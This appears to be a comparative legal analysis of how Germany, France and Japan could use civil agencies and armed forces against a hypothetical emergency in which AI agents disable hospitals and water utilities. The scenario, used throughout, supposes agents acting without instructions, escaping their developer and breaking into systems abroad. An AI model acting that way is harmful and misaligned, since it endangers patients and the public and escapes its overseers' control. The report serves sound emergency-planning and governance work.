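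The best German precedent is Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a rural district of 157,000 people. Ransomware encrypted its data on 6 July 2021, and the district could not process applications or make payments to residents. A spokesperson told Reuters that the administration was "almost completely paralyzed" (Claims Journal, *German Municipality Reports Country’s First ‘Cyber-Catastrophe’*, 2021). The district disconnected all its critical systems, according to suresecure, the private company it hired to investigate.

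The district declared a disaster three days after the attack. This gave it access to federal help, and BSI called the event Germany's first "cyber-catastrophe" (DW, *Rural German district declares disaster after cyberattack*, 2021). The Bundeswehr later sent a small team of computer specialists to help rebuild the network. The soldiers worked under Article 35(1), so nobody had to decide whether the event was a "particularly grave accident" or who was behind it. The district continued to lead the response, and the police ran the investigation.

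Recovery was slow even with the army's help. The disaster declaration remained in force until the end of January 2022, and the district lost 20 years of official emails, according to DW's *Cyber attack leads to state of emergency* (2023). The case is good evidence that German law lets the army help with a digital disaster, but it is weak evidence of how much that help is worth because public accounts contain little about what the soldiers achieved.

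### Germany's 2026 laws on drones and cyber defence

Two changes in 2026 gave German authorities more room to act before they know who is responsible. The first concerns drones, whose pilots are often untraceable, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026). The government's bill, published by the Bundestag as *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), lets the Bundeswehr use weapons or other means against a drone to prevent a particularly grave accident. When one state asks for help, the defence ministry can now decide without first getting the interior minister's agreement, and the defence minister can delegate the decision to officials. Parliament passed the bill unchanged in February, and the Bundesrat let it through on 6 March, according to its *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026).

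The drone law is a useful model because it depends on the danger, not on who the pilot is. But it covers only aircraft, so it would not help with AI agents on a server. It also leaves the cabinet's role unchanged when more than one state is in danger.

The second change is more relevant and gives the new powers to civil bodies. The Bundestag passed a cyber defence law on 12 November 2026, and the Bundesrat approved it eight days later. The BSI, the BKA and the Federal Police may forbid the operation of dangerous computer systems, redirect traffic, and read, delete or change data (dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026)). According to krone.at's *Cyberangriffe*, the two police forces can also disable servers abroad and, as a last resort, break into an attacker's system. Network operators and technology companies must cooperate (Deutschlandfunk's *Sicherheitsbehörden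 können bei Cyberangriffen künftig zurückschlagen* (2026)). It is unclear whether the law had taken effect by early December.

In the hospital and water case, these powers would let a civil body order a German cloud company to stop the agents, an order American agencies can't easily give. They might also cover agents that nobody directs. German police law generally lets officers deal with a danger before they know who is at fault, and the power to forbid a system's operation works the same way. However, the BKA's new task is to prevent dangers from "attacks" on computer security, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz* (2026). A federal government paper on international law, quoted in a Bundestag document, defines a cyberattack as an action someone initiates to cause harm. A court need not apply that definition to police law, but a company contesting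 a shutdown order could cite it.

It remains unclear who would be in charge in an emergency, a question the Greens raised when the Bundestag first debated the law in June (Bundestag's *Lob und Kritik zum Cyberabwehr-Gesetzentwurf* (2026)). In November their deputy Konstantin von Notz still complained of "counterproductive" duplication, while the far-right AfD wanted only BSI to have the powers, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag gibt Sicherheitsbehörden neue Cyberabwehr-Befugnisse* (2026). The criticism seems justified, because three bodies can now act against the same server and one might delete evidence that another needs.

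Bitkom, the digital industry's association, warned that attackers leave false trails, so the authorities could hit uninvolved people (taz's *Gesetzentwurf zur Cybersicherheit*). A remote operation against a server abroad carries much more of this risk than an order to a known cloud company, which carries little because the agents are on its machines.

The foreign intelligence service, the BND, is also gaining powers. In August the cabinet approved a plan that would let it manipulate foreign actors' computer systems during a cyberattack on Germany (Deutschlandfunk's *Bundeskabinett beschließt Geheimdienstreform* (2026)), and t3n's *Nachrichtendienst-Reform* (2026) reports that the Bundestag has since passed the reform. Because these powers require a foreign actor to be involved, they fit the case of an AI system acting alone much less well than the police powers do.

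### France: requisition, and two rarely used emergency powers

In a major crisis in France, the prime minister directs the government's response and usually has the interior minister run a joint crisis unit for domestic events. Prefects, who represent the state in each department, lead the response locally.

France's Defence Code bars the armed forces from acting on French territory for civil defence and security needs without a legal requisition, a formal demand from a civil authority. In practice, a prefect can also make a simpler request for transport, specialists or other help that involves no force. Government guidance tells officials to call on the armed forces when civil means are nonexistent, insufficient, unsuitable or unavailable. The civil authority sets the goal, while officers keep command of their troops.

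None of this depends on what caused the emergency, so a prefect could ask for military network specialists on the first day. France also uses soldiers at home far more freely than Germany does. After the terrorist attacks of January 2015, the government sent about 10,000 soldiers to patrol streets and guard buildings. The gendarmerie, which polices much of rural France, is a military force, although the interior minister directs its police work.

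In France, a state of siege transfers police powers from civil authorities to the armed forces, which may then search homes at night and ban meetings. The cabinet can declare one, but only Parliament can extend it beyond 12 days. A declaration requires imminent danger from a foreign war or an armed insurrection, so an emergency caused by AI agents acting alone would not qualify. No government has declared a state of siege since the present constitution took effect in 1958.

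Article 16 of the French constitution has no such requirement. It lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances demand if there is a serious and immediate threat to the country's institutions, independence, territory or treaty commitments, and the constitutional authorities can no longer function properly. AI agents that disabled hospitals and water pumps would not meet the second condition, because Parliament and the ministries would still be working. If the agents paralysed the government, the president could plausibly use Article 16 whatever had caused them to act, and could then put the armed forces in charge.

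Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used Article 16. He invoked it on 23 April 1961, after generals seized power in Algiers. Their revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the emergency powers until 29 September. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled the next year that it could not review his decision to invoke the article. Since 2008, members of parliament have been able to ask the Constitutional Council after 30 days whether the conditions for using the powers still hold. The council must give its opinion publicly, but it can't end the powers.

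### ANSSI and the power to enter an attacking system

France deliberately separates civil cyber defence from its intelligence services and armed forces. The national cyber agency, ANSSI, has been part of the prime minister's defence and security secretariat since 2009. It has no spying mission, unlike GCHQ, which houses Britain's cyber centre. The military cyber command, COMCYBER, reports to the chief of the defence staff and both defends military networks and conducts offensive operations. ANSSI and COMCYBER exchange information with the intelligence services in a cyber crisis coordination centre.

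This separation should make hospitals and companies more willing to show ANSSI their systems. It also means ANSSI has to wait for other services to share what they know about foreign hackers, though outsiders can't tell how long that takes.

ANSSI can act against cyberattacks as well as advise on them. Article L. 2321-2 of the Defence Code, which dates from 2013, lets state services, including ANSSI, enter the computers "at the origin of the attack" to find out what the attack is and neutralise its effects. The article covers attacks on systems that affect the nation's military or economic strength, its security or its ability to survive. The prime minister sets the conditions, and the text does not require a judge's approval or a finding that a foreign state is responsible.

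The word "attack" causes the same difficulty as in Germany. If the hospital and water case turned out to be autonomous misbehaviour, a lawyer could reasonably argue that agents that break into hospitals are attacking them, regardless of anyone's intent. No court appears to have considered this argument.

A 2013 French law lets the prime minister order operators of vital infrastructure to take specific measures in a "major crisis" that threatens the security of information systems. In an urgent case, a prefect can requisition goods and services to protect public health or safety. Prefects used this power in 2010 to reopen fuel depots during a strike, and might use it to make a data centre disconnect a customer. The government can also declare a state of emergency in response to a "public calamity", which strengthens the interior minister and the prefects rather than the army.

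French courts can review these measures, though sometimes only after they have ended. In May 2024, during riots in New Caledonia, the prime minister blocked TikTok throughout the territory for two weeks. A judge hearing urgent cases at the Conseil d'État refused to suspend the ban. Almost a year later the full court ruled it unlawful, because the government had imposed a total block with no fixed end and without first trying milder measures. The court accepted that a temporary block could be lawful in exceptional circumstances. A French order to shut down an AI service would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it had an end date and officials had considered narrower steps.

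### Japan: Article 9 and the routes for using the Self-Defense Forces

Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war and bars the country from ever maintaining "war potential". Governments have long read it as allowing the minimum force needed for self-defence, and that reading is the basis for the Self-Defense Forces. Article 9 does not address work such as helping a hospital, so the Self-Defense Forces Act sets the limits on it.

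| Type of operation | What must be happening | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Defence (Article 76) | An armed attack, or clear and imminent danger of one | The prime minister, normally with the Diet's approval beforehand |
| Public security (Articles 78 and 81) | Indirect aggression or another emergency that the police can't control | The prime minister, alone or at a governor's request |
| Cyber protection (Article 81-3) | A highly organised and planned foreign operation against important computers | The prime minister, at the request or with the consent of the National Public Safety Commission |
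| Disaster relief (Article 83) | A natural calamity or other disaster that threatens life or property | Usually the defence minister, at a governor's request |

When the prime minister orders a public-security operation without a governor's request, the Diet (Japan's parliament) must approve it within 20 days. If the Diet refuses, the troops must withdraw. The phrase "another emergency" is broad enough to cover rioting after an AI system fails, whatever caused the failure. But no prime minister appears to have used either public-security route, and the first use would cause a major political dispute.

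Japanese governors ask the Self-Defense Forces (SDF) for disaster relief many times a year. When the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, the SDF's chemical specialists went in under the disaster provisions to identify the gas and clean the trains, and nobody first had to prove who was responsible. The same provisions would probably cover water trucks, medics and generators in an AI emergency. It is less clear that they would cover network specialists, since a hospital that has lost only its records may not be suffering a "disaster". Governors and defence officials also consider whether the help is urgent and whether anyone else could provide it, and private companies often could.

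Civilians would lead in each of these cases except defence. Governors and mayors manage disasters locally. The National Cybersecurity Office, part of Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, which works for the prime minister, has coordinated cyber policy since July 2025.

### Japan's active cyber defence laws

In May 2025 the Diet passed two laws on "active cyber defence", which means finding and disabling hostile systems before they do serious damage. Specially appointed officers of the National Police Agency act first. They can order whoever runs a dangerous server to stop it or delete harmful programs, and can do so remotely themselves in urgent cases that could seriously harm people or property. They must consult the foreign minister before acting on a server abroad.

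The SDF join only if three further conditions hold. A foreign actor must be conducting a particularly organised and planned operation, the response must need the SDF's special skills or information, and the National Public Safety Commission, the civilian body that oversees the police, must request or agree to the SDF's involvement. Soldiers then work with the police under largely the same rules. The SDF have more freedom to protect their own computers and those of American forces in Japan.

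A new independent body, whose five members are appointed with the Diet's consent, must approve each operation in advance. If there is no time, the police or the SDF can act first and notify the body afterwards. That exception is necessary, but AI agents can spread so quickly that it might become the usual procedure in an AI emergency.

The laws also let the government analyse some communications, although Article 21 of the constitution protects their secrecy. To respect that protection, the Diet limited collection to traffic with at least one end abroad, unless an operator agrees to more. Software must automatically select technical data, such as network addresses and commands, and discard the rest before an official sees it, so nobody should be reading emails. The independent body must approve any collection without the operator's consent. This power does not cover traffic between two Japanese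 servers, so officials could miss AI agents already running inside the country.

The laws take effect in stages.

| Part | Latest start date under the law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight body | May 2026 | Should be in operation |
| Police and SDF action against servers | November 2026 | Should be in force, since the government had announced a start on 1 October |
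| Collecting communications without consent | November 2027 | Probably not yet in force |

For now, Japan can act against a server but must rely on victims, companies and allies to find it. No operation under the new powers appears to be public.

### The hospital and water case in each country

Suppose the agents disable hospitals in one region and water utilities in another, and run partly on rented local servers and partly on servers abroad.

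| | Germany | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely lead on the first morning | The two states, with BSI and the interior ministry | The prime minister's crisis unit and the prefects, with ANSSI | The Cabinet Secretariat and the governors |
| Stopping the local servers | An order from BSI, the BKA or the Federal Police, once the new law is in force | An order from the prime minister or a prefect, or action by ANSSI | An order or remote action by the National Police Agency |
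| Military specialists for a hospital | Technical help under Article 35(1) | A prefect's request | Uncertain, perhaps a governor's disaster request |
| Military action on a server abroad | Very doubtful without an armed attack | Possible if the prime minister allows it | Only against an organised foreign operation |
| Quickest outside check | Bundesrat | Urgent ruling by an administrative judge | Independent oversight body |

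All three countries could start most of the useful work without knowing the cause, and none would need soldiers to stop the local servers. Germany's difficulty would be convening the cabinet, which would have to meet before any coercive use of the army under Article 35(3) because two states were affected. This might take hours if ministers were travelling or had lost their email, but technical help would not have to wait. The interior and defence ministries have planned joint cyber exercises, according to dpa-AFX's *Regierung plant stärkere Cyberabwehr*, and could use one to practise reaching the whole cabinet quickly.

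France would probably move fastest, since the prime minister can direct ANSSI, the prefects and the armed forces through one crisis unit. But prior control is weaker, because no independent body has to approve an operation against a foreign server.

In Japan the case would depend much more on attribution. Suppose the prime minister sent the SDF against the foreign servers in the early afternoon because a foreign state seemed responsible, and at 6 p.m. the developer found in its logs that its agents had acted without instructions. The SDF would then lose their legal basis for continuing, but the police could probably carry on. The handover might be easy because the two would already be working together, but the police would need the access and tools that had justified sending the SDF.

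### Where an AI system acting alone is hard to place

Disaster rules mostly ignore intent, which suits an AI emergency, but they were written for floods, fires and explosions. If an AI system opened a dam's gates, the resulting flood would plainly count as a disaster in all three countries. If it only erased medical records, whether that counted would depend on what happened to the patients. The German district of Anhalt-Bitterfeld declared a disaster over purely digital damage, but it acted under state law, and the Constitutional Court's standard for deploying troops is much higher.

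Rules about armed attack or war fit an AI emergency worst. A foreign government's AI agent might conceivably carry out an armed attack by accident, but a company's runaway software is neither a war nor an insurrection. France's state of siege and Japan's defence operations therefore could not be used in that case, even if many people died. Germany's two-thirds vote adds a political check, because a cabinet that only suspected a foreign state was responsible would have to convince part of the opposition.

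Foreign origin is the hardest test to apply, because it can refer to a server, a company or a government. AI agents that escaped from an American developer and reached Japan would come from abroad, but nobody would have organised or planned the harm, so Japan's police could act against them but the SDF apparently could not. The Diet could close this gap by letting the SDF help whenever a dangerous system abroad was beyond the police's skills, while still requiring the independent body's approval. This would allow military operations against servers in countries that had done nothing wrong, so the foreign minister's advice would become more important.
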